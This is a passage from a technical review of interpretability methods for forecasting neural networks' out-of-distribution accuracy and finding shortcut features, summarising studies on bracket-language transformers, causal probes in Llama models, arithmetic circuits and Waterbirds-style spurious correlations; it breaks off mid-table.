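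PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mostly test changes of style, where the object in the picture still determines the label, so they provide no evidence about concept shift. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues generated images that changed gradually from paintings to photographs, and CAS fell steadily as the style moved further from the original. This shows that the score responds to the size of a covariate shift, but the experiment didn't test whether accuracy also fell.

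### What the extraction costs

For ResNet-50, scoring 2,048 units at each of three layers takes 6,144 forward passes per class, and finding the edges takes another 30. With seven classes and three source domains, a single ResNet-50 needs about 130,000 passes over batches of images, and a ViT-B/16 needs about 50,000. On DomainNet, with 345 classes and five source domains, ResNet-50 would need more than ten million. Testing a random sample of units takes fewer passes but may miss important units. The published procedure also repeats each ablation for every class. One pass over a mixed batch measures the effect on all the classes in it, so a better implementation could need far fewer passes.

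The adapters must also be trained. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that CAS therefore takes more compute than scores computed directly from the weights, though they consider it lighter than methods that retrain the network, such as ProjNorm. For convolutional networks, the circuits in these experiments consist entirely of adapter units. If a clinic inserted and trained adapters in a finished classifier it had bought, the result would be a different classifier. The clinic could use another extraction method, but the reported correlations are for circuits built with adapters.

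## Predicting a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can list all the rules an image network might have learned, so it is hard to test whether its circuits reveal the one it did learn. With artificial data, researchers can choose the candidate rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on strings of brackets that fit two rules. They then used each network's attention patterns on those strings to predict which rule it would follow on strings where the two rules give different answers.

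### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Each network reads a string and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, the answer is true if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
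| `(()())` | true | true | Source |
| `())())` | false | false | Source |
| `())(()` | true | false | Target |

The source data contain only strings on which the rules agree, so a network can classify them all correctly using either rule. The target data are 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Nothing in the source data determines which answer is right for these strings, but Li and colleagues scored "false" as correct, so a network that follows the nesting rule gets 100% and one that counts gets 0%.

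They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers (about 53,000, 103,000 and 153,000 parameters), varying the number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on source strings. On the target, 66 scored exactly 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and the rest scored in between.

Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed a third rule on the target data, answering true whenever the string began with an opening bracket. This rule would be right only about 75% of the time on the source data, so the networks must have used a more accurate method there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Testing only on source data would not reveal it.

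### Attention heads that track the nesting

To find signs of the nesting rule, Li and colleagues examined the attention pattern at the end of each string, where the network produces its answer. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that position. In `())())`, the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, so the third, fifth and sixth positions are violations.

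Suppose a head gives the six brackets weights of 0.02, 0.01, 0.30, 0.03, 0.28 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.1 exactly separates the violations from the other positions, so the head tracks violations on this string. It would also count as tracking them if the large weights fell on exactly the other three positions. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the source strings that contain both violations and non-violations.

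Nearly all the hierarchical heads were either violation-detecting or sign-matching, and sign-matching heads were much more common. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise put more weight on the other positions.

A network that only counts brackets has no obvious use for this information, so the natural guess is that a network with a hierarchical head follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, this guess was right for 96% of those that had such a head, taking a target accuracy above 50% as the sign of nesting. It missed 32% of the networks that followed the rule. (No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned to nest.)

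The 96% is slightly inflated, because very few two-layer networks leaned clearly towards counting. But the heads also helped predict behaviour among networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group with mixed behaviour, the networks without hierarchical heads had a median target accuracy no higher than the lower quartile of those with them.

One could also try to predict a network's rule from its training settings. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

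| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A network's training settings predict its behaviour much better than its internals do when similar networks have already been tested on the target, but they are almost useless when its combination of depth and weight decay is new. The internals help in that case. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predict slightly better than the hierarchical heads, but a predictor that uses them must be trained on other networks' behaviour on the target, which the rule based on the heads doesn't require.

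### Forming English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. A network should turn "The cat does chase the birds that do sing" into "Does the cat chase the birds that do sing?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every source sentence.

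In a sentence such as "The cat that doesn't purr does sleep", moving the main auxiliary to the front gives the question "Does the cat that doesn't purr sleep?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the cat that purr does sleep?"

Of the 79 networks, 59 had an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of source sentences. Using the presence of such a head to predict that a network would move the main auxiliary gave a precision of 76% and a recall of 85%.

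Those figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, followed the main-clause rule. The share was only modestly higher among networks with the head, at 76%, and was about 40% among those without it. The signal may be weak partly because a head that always finds the first auxiliary would pass the same test on source sentences. The bracket heads don't have this problem, because tracking violations requires more than counting.

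### Ablating the predictive heads

To test whether hierarchical heads produce the nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues replaced every attention pattern in the bracket networks with equal weights on all earlier positions. Accuracy on source strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on target strings changed a lot. Networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation, while networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often, even though these heads had been associated with following the rule. Ablating one head at a time and substituting average attention patterns gave the same result.

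However, the reversal appeared when Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on target strings. A forecast can use only behaviour on source strings, and when they sorted the heads by that, ablation tended to lower target accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on the source switched to favouring violations on the target. So a pattern can indicate a rule while working against it, but the heads used for the forecasts seem mostly to have supported the rule.

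In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads changed target accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and left source accuracy perfect. The heads in these networks predicted the rule but did not noticeably affect its use.

The effects of ablation on source and target accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup components that compensate for an ablated component on familiar inputs but not on new ones. If so, an ablation that does no harm on source data is weak evidence that the component won't matter on new inputs. Forecasts that rely on ablation to find which features a model uses may therefore miss some of them.

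### Judging one answer at a time

Results differ for larger models. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features with a causal role in producing an answer were the most reliable signs of whether the answer was right. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters.

One of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical prompt, Alice and Bob were working at the shop, and Bob decided to give a book to someone. The model has to name the person mentioned only once, Alice. According to earlier work on the task, a language model solves it by storing the position of the right name (first or second) and then copying the name from that position.

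Their better method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether this stored position still works on a new prompt:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Find where the model stores the position. Huang and colleagues learned a projection of the activations onto 256 dimensions, chosen so that copying those values from one prompt to another changes the answer in the way that changing the position would.
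3. Run the model on the new prompt, which might contain Chinese names, and record the 256 values and the answer.
4. Copy the values into the model while it processes one of the prompts from step 1. If it gave the first name on the new prompt, it should now give the first name here too.
5. Repeat step 4 with k different prompts. The score is the share in which the model gives the expected name.

If the model has stored a garbled position, the copied values will produce inconsistent answers and a low score. But if the model has clearly stored the wrong position and answered accordingly, and the engineer infers the position from that answer, the copies will agree with it and the score will be high. The method therefore detects a broken mechanism but can miss errors that arise when a working mechanism uses a wrong value.

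Value probing uses the same 256 values but doesn't copy them anywhere:

1. Label each correctly answered prompt with the position of the right name.
2. Train a linear classifier to read that position from the 256 values.
3. Apply it to the new prompt and use its highest probability as the score.

A score of 0.98 means the classifier identifies the position clearly, while 0.55 means the activations lie near the boundary between first and second. Computing this score takes less compute than counterfactual simulation, which runs the model k extra times for each answer. However, a linear classifier's confidence rises with distance from its boundary, so very unusual activations can also get a high score.

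### Results on five tasks

Besides IOI, Huang and colleagues used four tasks:

- PriceTag asks whether a price lies between two others.
- RAVEL asks which country a city is in.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.
- UnlearnHP tells the model not to answer questions about Harry Potter, then asks it which book a passage comes from. A correct response doesn't reveal the answer.

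The prompts for each task were changed in two ways that kept the correct answers the same, so all ten tests are of covariate shift. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones under one change per task. Confidence is the average log-probability of the first words in the answer. The two linear probes were trained on examples of right and wrong answers, one using activations at the end of the prompt and the other using the causal variable.

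| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
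| UnlearnHP, rephrased question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average AUC improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its lead was smaller and less consistent on the unchanged tasks.

Comparing the two probes isolates the effect of causality better, because those earlier methods differ from counterfactual simulation in other ways too. The probes perform almost identically on MMLU and UnlearnHP because the causal variable is at the end of the prompt in those tasks. On the six changes to the other three tasks, the causal probe scored higher every time, by 0.11 on average. However, when the IOI prompt was rephrased as a question about a story, a probe on activations outside the causal variable scored 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the causal probe.

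A series of tests on RAVEL compared confidence with counterfactual simulation as the shift got larger. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country, and the country varied between tests. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89% and both methods had an AUC of 0.93, using the better of two settings for confidence. With cities from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the AUC fell to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

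Confidence didn't reliably become more useful in larger models. Huang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13b-chat and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the unchanged RAVEL task. Confidence was weakest for Llama-2-13b-chat, with an AUC of 0.65 at best, compared with 0.88 for counterfactual simulation. They didn't run counterfactual simulation on Llama-3-70B-Instruct because of the compute required.

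The method works best on tasks where it is least needed, such as finding the name that occurs once or comparing three prices, because a few lines of code can check those answers. On MMLU, where the right answers are harder to obtain, researchers know little about the mechanism beyond how the model chooses an option, and the method is only slightly better than using the model's confidence. The method also can't detect concept shift. If a city passes from one country to another after training, the model will retrieve the old country just as it did before.

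### Does the signal have to be causal?

Li and colleagues argue that a forecast needs only a reliable association. They point out that geneticists use associations between traits, such as red hair and painkiller tolerance, without first testing the mechanism. Requiring a causal test could make forecasts worse. Ablating the bracket networks' attention had almost no effect on source data, so an engineer who kept only the heads that passed that test would have discarded a signal with 96% precision.

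The argument for using causal features is that a feature the model doesn't use has no particular reason to stay associated with the right answer. A probe can learn any difference between the prompts that a model gets right and wrong, such as their length, and a new prompt template can break that link. The model is less likely to answer correctly when the variable it uses to compute the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues saw an association fail under shift when their predictor based on training settings fell from 0.95 to 0.54 on new settings.

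A representation that causally affects a model's answer doesn't necessarily help predict whether the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that had strong effects on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it answers correctly. For example, if a model always processes a city's name correctly but sometimes fails to retrieve the country, checking how it processed the name won't help predict whether it gets the country right.

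Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. Li and colleagues compare many networks and measure the heads only on source strings, so new strings can't affect the measurement. Their forecast relies on the training that produces nesting also tending to produce hierarchical heads. Huang and colleagues compare answers from one model and measure its activations on the changed prompts. The change can therefore alter a feature that the model doesn't use, and a probe that relies on that feature will give the wrong score even if the answer is unaffected.

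A non-causal signal is reasonable for choosing among networks if it has worked on other networks of the same kind. Li and colleagues had 270 networks on which to check this. A company that licenses one large language model usually has no such collection, and it wants to know which of the model's answers to trust. It has more reason to insist on a causal signal, but only if somebody has worked out the mechanism the model uses for the company's task.

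### Circuit stability

Predicting a model's behaviour may not require knowing its complete mechanism. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks only whether a model uses the same components for different versions of a task. Like the vector versions of the Circuit Shift Score, Sun's method scores the importance of every connection. Each score is how much ablating the connection changes the model's performance, and Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. A model's stability is the average rank correlation between its soft circuits for two randomly chosen subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, stability is the lowest of these averages.

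Sun tested the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on addition, divided into 64 subtasks by the number of digits (one to eight) in each of the two numbers. Linking subtasks whose circuits had a rank correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. In one group, for example, the two numbers were equally long, while in others the first or the second number was much longer.

A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a should add a six-digit number and a three-digit number the same way in either order. Gemma used different circuits for the two orders, and it got 63% of problems right when the six-digit number came first but only 41% when the three-digit number did. It also used different circuits when the second of two six-digit numbers was replaced with a seven-digit one, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 22%.

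Sun made this comparison after the fact. Sun extracted each circuit from the same kind of problem used to measure the model's accuracy, and the performance measure uses the right answers. Someone who already had seven-digit problems with answers could count the model's mistakes. The results support the idea that a change of circuit accompanies a change in accuracy, but forecasting accuracy on seven-digit problems would require using only circuits found on shorter numbers.

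A second experiment shows that a stable circuit isn't always desirable. Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses never change the answer, yet when Sun added parentheses, the model used significantly different circuits and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer: "not (False and False)" is true, but "(not False) and False" is false. The model again used different circuits, and its performance was much more stable. An engineer therefore has to know whether two subtasks should use the same computation before interpreting a difference between their circuits.

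Sun also asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sports were plausible. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning raised accuracy and circuit stability. But, as Sun acknowledges, the stability score mostly reflects how much the circuit varies from sample to sample, because the subtasks were random parts of one dataset. Sun describes the choice of tasks and models as fairly limited and notes that the results may depend on how finely one divides the network into components.

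### Shared circuits for arithmetic in words and digits

A September 2026 study comes closer to a forecast, because it finds the circuit in one format and uses it to predict success in another. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models were:

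- Qwen-3 with 0.6, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters
- Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion
- Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion
- OLMo-3 with 7 and 32 billion
- Mistral with 7 billion
- Phi-4 with 14 billion

For each problem, the researchers made a second version with every plus and minus sign swapped. They then used gradients to estimate how much each unit in the feedforward layers contributed to the model's preference for its original answer over its answer to the swapped version, whether or not those answers were right. The numeric circuit is the 1% of units with the highest average estimated contribution on problems written in digits.

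They report two measures, overlap and loading. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the numeric circuit and the top 1% of units for another format. Loading is the sum of a single problem's scores over the units in the numeric circuit.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
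| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits have about a quarter of their units in common. Two random sets of the same size would have an overlap of about 0.005. In all 13 models, ranking the three languages by overlap gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. These 13 results aren't independent, though, because language models tend to learn from similar text. With only 13 models, the correlation for Italian isn't statistically significant.

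Loading also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. Its correlation with correctness was positive and significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median values of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Models almost always failed when loading was low but could succeed or fail when it was high, so loading is better for rejecting answers than for approving them.

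To check the gradient estimates, de Varda and colleagues copied the numeric circuit's activations from each original problem into the model while it processed the swapped version. The model was more likely to have solved a problem if this restored more of its original preference. The relation was significant in 32 of 38 combinations of model and language and much stronger than for random units, so by this test the signal has a causal basis.

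Loading still doesn't beat a simple output measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared it with the entropy of the model's prediction for the start of its answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. Loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, 5.3% in Spanish and 6.0% in Italian, while entropy explained 11.9%, 20.4% and 11.1%. Loading added significant information in all three languages, but entropy is the better choice if only one measure can be used, and it doesn't require a circuit.

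The choice of problems used to find the circuit also matters. In a separate test on the same model, de Varda and colleagues extracted one circuit from problems in digits that the model solved and another from those it failed. For English, loading on the first circuit correlated with correctness at 0.38, and loading on the second at −0.05. The method therefore needs a format in which the model is known to do well, though it doesn't need an answer for every problem. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the relation holds or when it should break, and they can't tell what computation the shared units carry out.

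### Probes and features that stop working

A probe for correctness is a classifier trained on source data, so it depends on the i.i.d. assumption just as the model it monitors does. The probe that Huang and colleagues trained at the end of the prompt shows how much performance can suffer when that assumption fails.

| Task | AUC on source prompts | AUC after each of the two changes |
|---|---|---|
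| PriceTag | 0.96 | 0.63 and 0.84 |
| IOI | 0.82 | 0.61 and 0.44 |
| RAVEL | 0.90 | 0.81 and 0.86 |
| MMLU | 0.80 | 0.78 and 0.69 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.94 | 0.83 and 0.65 |

On source prompts, the probe averages 0.88, compared with 0.80 for confidence. After the changes, the probe averages 0.71 and confidence 0.72, so looking inside the model no longer gives an advantage. On the rephrased IOI prompts, the probe scores 0.44, which is worse than guessing, and its results on held-out source prompts did not predict this.

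De Varda and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026. They trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would correctly answer problems written in digits, and the probes reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on those problems. When they applied the probes to problems written in words, loading on the numeric circuit explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as either probe, although the loading was not fitted to any examples labelled right or wrong.

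A related problem with sparse autoencoders is that the features they find in one kind of text may not carry over to another. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers name each feature after the inputs that activate it, and might then monitor the ones that seem relevant to a failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature for refusing requests, found on chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Paulo and Belrose also reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

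Lee and colleagues use the example of a neuron in a translation model to explain part of the difficulty. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors and one that responds to men are active on the same sentences. A researcher can name the neuron either way, and only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job shows which name is right. A feature's label can therefore be underspecified in the same way as the rule in a bracket network.

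The evidence on sparse autoencoders mostly concerns whether their features keep their meaning. It doesn't show how much worse those features would get at predicting a model's errors after a shift. Still, negative results on practical tasks led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give the research lower priority in 2025.

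## Finding shortcut features before they fail

A low score from one of the earlier methods is a sign that a model may fail, but it seldom shows which feature is responsible. In a shortcut audit, the engineer lists the features the model relies on, asks which of them could stop predicting the label, and measures how much worse the model performs when one of them does. The result is a conditional forecast, such as how far accuracy will fall if gulls no longer appear over water.

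### The steps of an audit

1. Extract candidate features, for example by decomposing the model's activations into recurring patterns.
2. Measure how strongly the output depends on each one.
3. Ask someone who knows the domain which links to the label are stable.
4. Test the model on inputs that lack a suspect feature or pair it with the wrong class.

No extraction method is known to find every shortcut feature. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) applied a form of principal component analysis to the activations of an ImageNet network and found that eucalyptus counted towards "koala" and forest towards "mountain bike". An earlier method had missed both and had reported no shortcuts for 46 of the 100 classes in the newer study's collection.

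A model's dependence on a cue can sometimes be measured without its internals. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, using training examples that contain a cue but whose correct label contradicts it. Suppose a director's name is common in favourable film reviews. If a classifier mislabels as favourable 30% of the unfavourable reviews that contain the name, but only 10% of those that don't, the name is probably influencing its predictions. With 100 unfavourable reviews that contain the name and 1,000 that don't, the difference is nearly six standard errors. The test fails if the name never appears in an unfavourable review, which is also when a classifier is most likely to learn the shortcut.

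Judging whether a feature is stable requires knowledge from outside the model. Water and feathers may influence a bird classifier equally, and nothing in its weights shows that a gull still has feathers when it is away from water.

The final test should check both images of the class without the suspected shortcut and images of other classes with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to some of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network got worse at recognising ships with the patch, which shows that the patch pushed its predictions towards "dog". It also got worse at recognising dogs without the patch, which shows that it had come to rely on the patch.

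Removing half the input is sometimes enough to reveal a shortcut. Lee and colleagues recall that classifiers meant to judge whether one sentence follows from another could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two. Those classifiers must have been using something other than the relation between the sentences.

### Decodable features and used features

As noted earlier, a probe can find a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a representation of bird photographs has two coordinates. The first, b, is +1 for a gull and −1 for a thrush. The second, g, is +1 for water and −1 for woodland. Two classifiers share this representation, and each answers "gull" when its score is positive:

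s₁ = 2b

s₂ = 2b + 3g

A probe can predict the background perfectly from g in both cases. To see which classifier uses the background, an engineer can ablate g by setting it to its average, 0.

| Photograph | s₁, before and after | s₂ before | s₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over water | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gull in woodland | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Thrush in woodland | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| Thrush over water | −2 | 1 | −2 |

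Ablation always changes the second classifier's score, s₂, and never the first's, s₁. The change corrects the second classifier's answers on birds in unusual surroundings but doesn't affect its answers on birds in their usual surroundings. An engineer who measured only accuracy on ordinary photographs would therefore wrongly conclude that the background didn't matter.

Removing a feature with unit direction v from a representation z changes any linear score s(z) = w·z + c by −(z·v)(w·v). A probe's success depends on how z·v varies with the feature, but the classifier uses the feature only if w·v is nonzero.

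Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, produced the same separation in a real network. They trained DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images. They then tested it on birds that each appeared on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalizing the output's dependence on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. Under three of the penalties, the direction that had encoded the background before training still identified it almost perfectly. A background probe would therefore not have distinguished a network that relied on the shortcut from one that largely ignored it.

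Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction if it removes only part of the feature. Fel and colleagues also trained the network while equalising the average activations for the two backgrounds at its ninth layer. A newly fitted linear probe there had an AUC of only 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98 because the way the activations varied together still encoded the background. Within two layers, linear probes worked again. This network had adapted to the erasure during training, so a feature may be less well hidden in a classifier that is ablated only after training. Still, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores the feature, unless a non-linear probe also fails to detect the feature afterwards.

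The choice of direction also affects worst-group accuracy. Penalising dependence along the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds gave about 90% on a frozen network, while using the direction of a logistic probe gave about 80%. A probe can improve its accuracy by using coordinates that only cancel noise, whereas the difference of averages follows the change that the background causes. Swapping the background in the photograph itself avoids the need to choose a direction.

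### Gradient probes on misclassified images

The examples so far assume that someone already suspects the background. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for shortcuts using the mistakes of a finished classifier. They need held-out images with class labels, but no labels for the background or any other suspected feature. For each class, their method has four steps:

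1. Cut the images that the classifier assigns to the class into patches and collect the patches' activations at a late layer.
2. Factor the table of activations into a few concepts, so that each patch is approximately a sum of concepts in non-negative amounts.
3. For every image that the classifier wrongly left out of the class or wrongly put into it, move the activations a small way towards the right answer: a′ = a − d∇ₐL, where L is the loss with the true label and d is the step size. The weights stay fixed.
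4. Record which concepts this switches on or off.

A gull that the classifier missed still has a beak and feathers, so the evidence it lacks may well be water. A thrush that the classifier called a gull probably has water behind it. Correcting the first mistake should therefore add the water concept, and correcting the second should remove it. The bias score of a concept is

S = ½(E_FN + E_FP)

where E_FN is the share of missed images in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. E_FP is the reverse for images wrongly assigned to the class. If correcting 40 missed gulls adds water in 30 of them, correcting 40 false gulls removes it in 24, and no image changes the other way, S is (0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

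The reasoning is weaker when the classifier missed a gull because a branch hid its head. The missing evidence is then the beak, so the correction may add a legitimate concept.

Vitry and colleagues tested the flagged concepts by removing them from the activations of new images, without retraining the model. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Concepts removed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
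| None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Flagged concepts | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Same number, chosen at random | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the method found something harmful. For CelebA, the figure for random removal has a standard error of 17.9 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. The concepts flagged in CelebA also had little to do with gender, the expected shortcut. Their patches mostly showed the shape and length of hair, which a domain expert might have accepted as a reasonable basis for recognising blond hair.

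Although the paper's title calls the method label-free, it needs class labels and enough mistakes to analyse. If the held-out images all follow the shortcut, the network will make few of the mistakes that reveal it. Vitry and colleagues suggest using stress tests or shifted data then. False alarms are also possible, because a concept needs a score of only 0.55 to be flagged. In networks trained on digits with no link between colour and class, no concept scored above 0.7, so some may still have passed the threshold.

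### Concept circuits from cross-layer transcoders

Vitry and colleagues' concepts describe one layer. In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, traced how concepts at different layers of a vision transformer influence one another. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the transformer's feedforward blocks using a small number of active features:

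zˡ = φ(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k≤l} Dᵏ⃗ˡ zᵏ

Here xˡ is the input to the feedforward block at layer l, E is the encoder, φ keeps only a few features active, and zˡ contains their strengths. The decoders D reconstruct the block's output from the features at layer l and all earlier layers.

Each feature s has decoder vectors, which it adds to later layers, and each feature t has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it. The raw weight of the connection from s to t is the inner product

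w(s→t) = (Σₗ d_{s,l}) · e_t

where the sum covers the layers between them. It comes from the transcoder's weights alone and is the same for every image. However, two features can have a large raw weight and almost never be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active. The reweighted connections form what they call the global concept circuit.

They tested the circuits on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the ten most important concepts for each class with their average values. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

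| Concepts ablated | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by reweighted connection | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The reweighted connections clearly identify concepts that the models use. To find shortcuts automatically, Chen and colleagues look for concepts with a high weight but low co-activation with the class's main concept, reasoning that the model relies on these concepts even though they rarely accompany the class. They give two examples, graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. *Spurious Features Everywhere* also reports both. Two examples don't show how many shortcuts the rule misses or how often it flags a concept that isn't a shortcut.

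The rule has a serious weakness when a shortcut feature appears with nearly every example of a class. If water appears behind 95% of gulls, it has both high co-activation and high weight, so the rule classifies it as causal. Chen and colleagues pool images from three collections to avoid the bias of any one, but this works only if some of the collections show gulls without water more often, and people tend to photograph gulls near water. It is also somewhat unclear which weight the rule uses. If it uses the raw weight, a high weight with low co-activation is the same pattern that Chen and colleagues attribute to interference between unrelated features.

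Their 11.0% advantage comes from a separate test in which they tried to remove a shortcut they already knew about. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations of Waterbirds and extracted one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They assumed that the features common to both circuits identify the birds, and ablated the rest.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
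|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE (concepts chosen by hand) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The 11.0% is the percentage-point difference between 0.71 and 0.60 on one group. Accuracy on landbirds fell by three points. The comparison omits landbirds on water, but a classifier that predicted "waterbird" more often would also improve on waterbirds on land. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders capture attention only indirectly and that the global circuits don't fully represent causal relations.

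### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Confirming a suspected shortcut is easier than discovering an unknown one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested post hoc explanations on both tasks by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to one class.

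They first checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the linked class. A network counted as reliant if more than 85% did, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Attribution maps highlight the pixels that influenced an answer.
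- Concept activation (TCAV) measures how sensitive the answer is to a concept that the user specifies with examples.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

On tagged hand X-rays, the attribution maps of the network that relied on the tag resembled an ideal map of the tag alone, with similarities between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the normal network's maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected the normal network by mistake. On dog photographs, the simplest attribution method gave the normal network a higher similarity (0.76) than the reliant one (0.71).

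If the engineer doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged images, the maps have no tag to highlight. Most of the attribution methods did produce rather different maps for the two networks on such images, but in practice an engineer has no normal copy of the network for comparison. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur even when the user tested for it. When the user tested only other concepts, TCAV's results for the reliant and normal networks didn't differ significantly.

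Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
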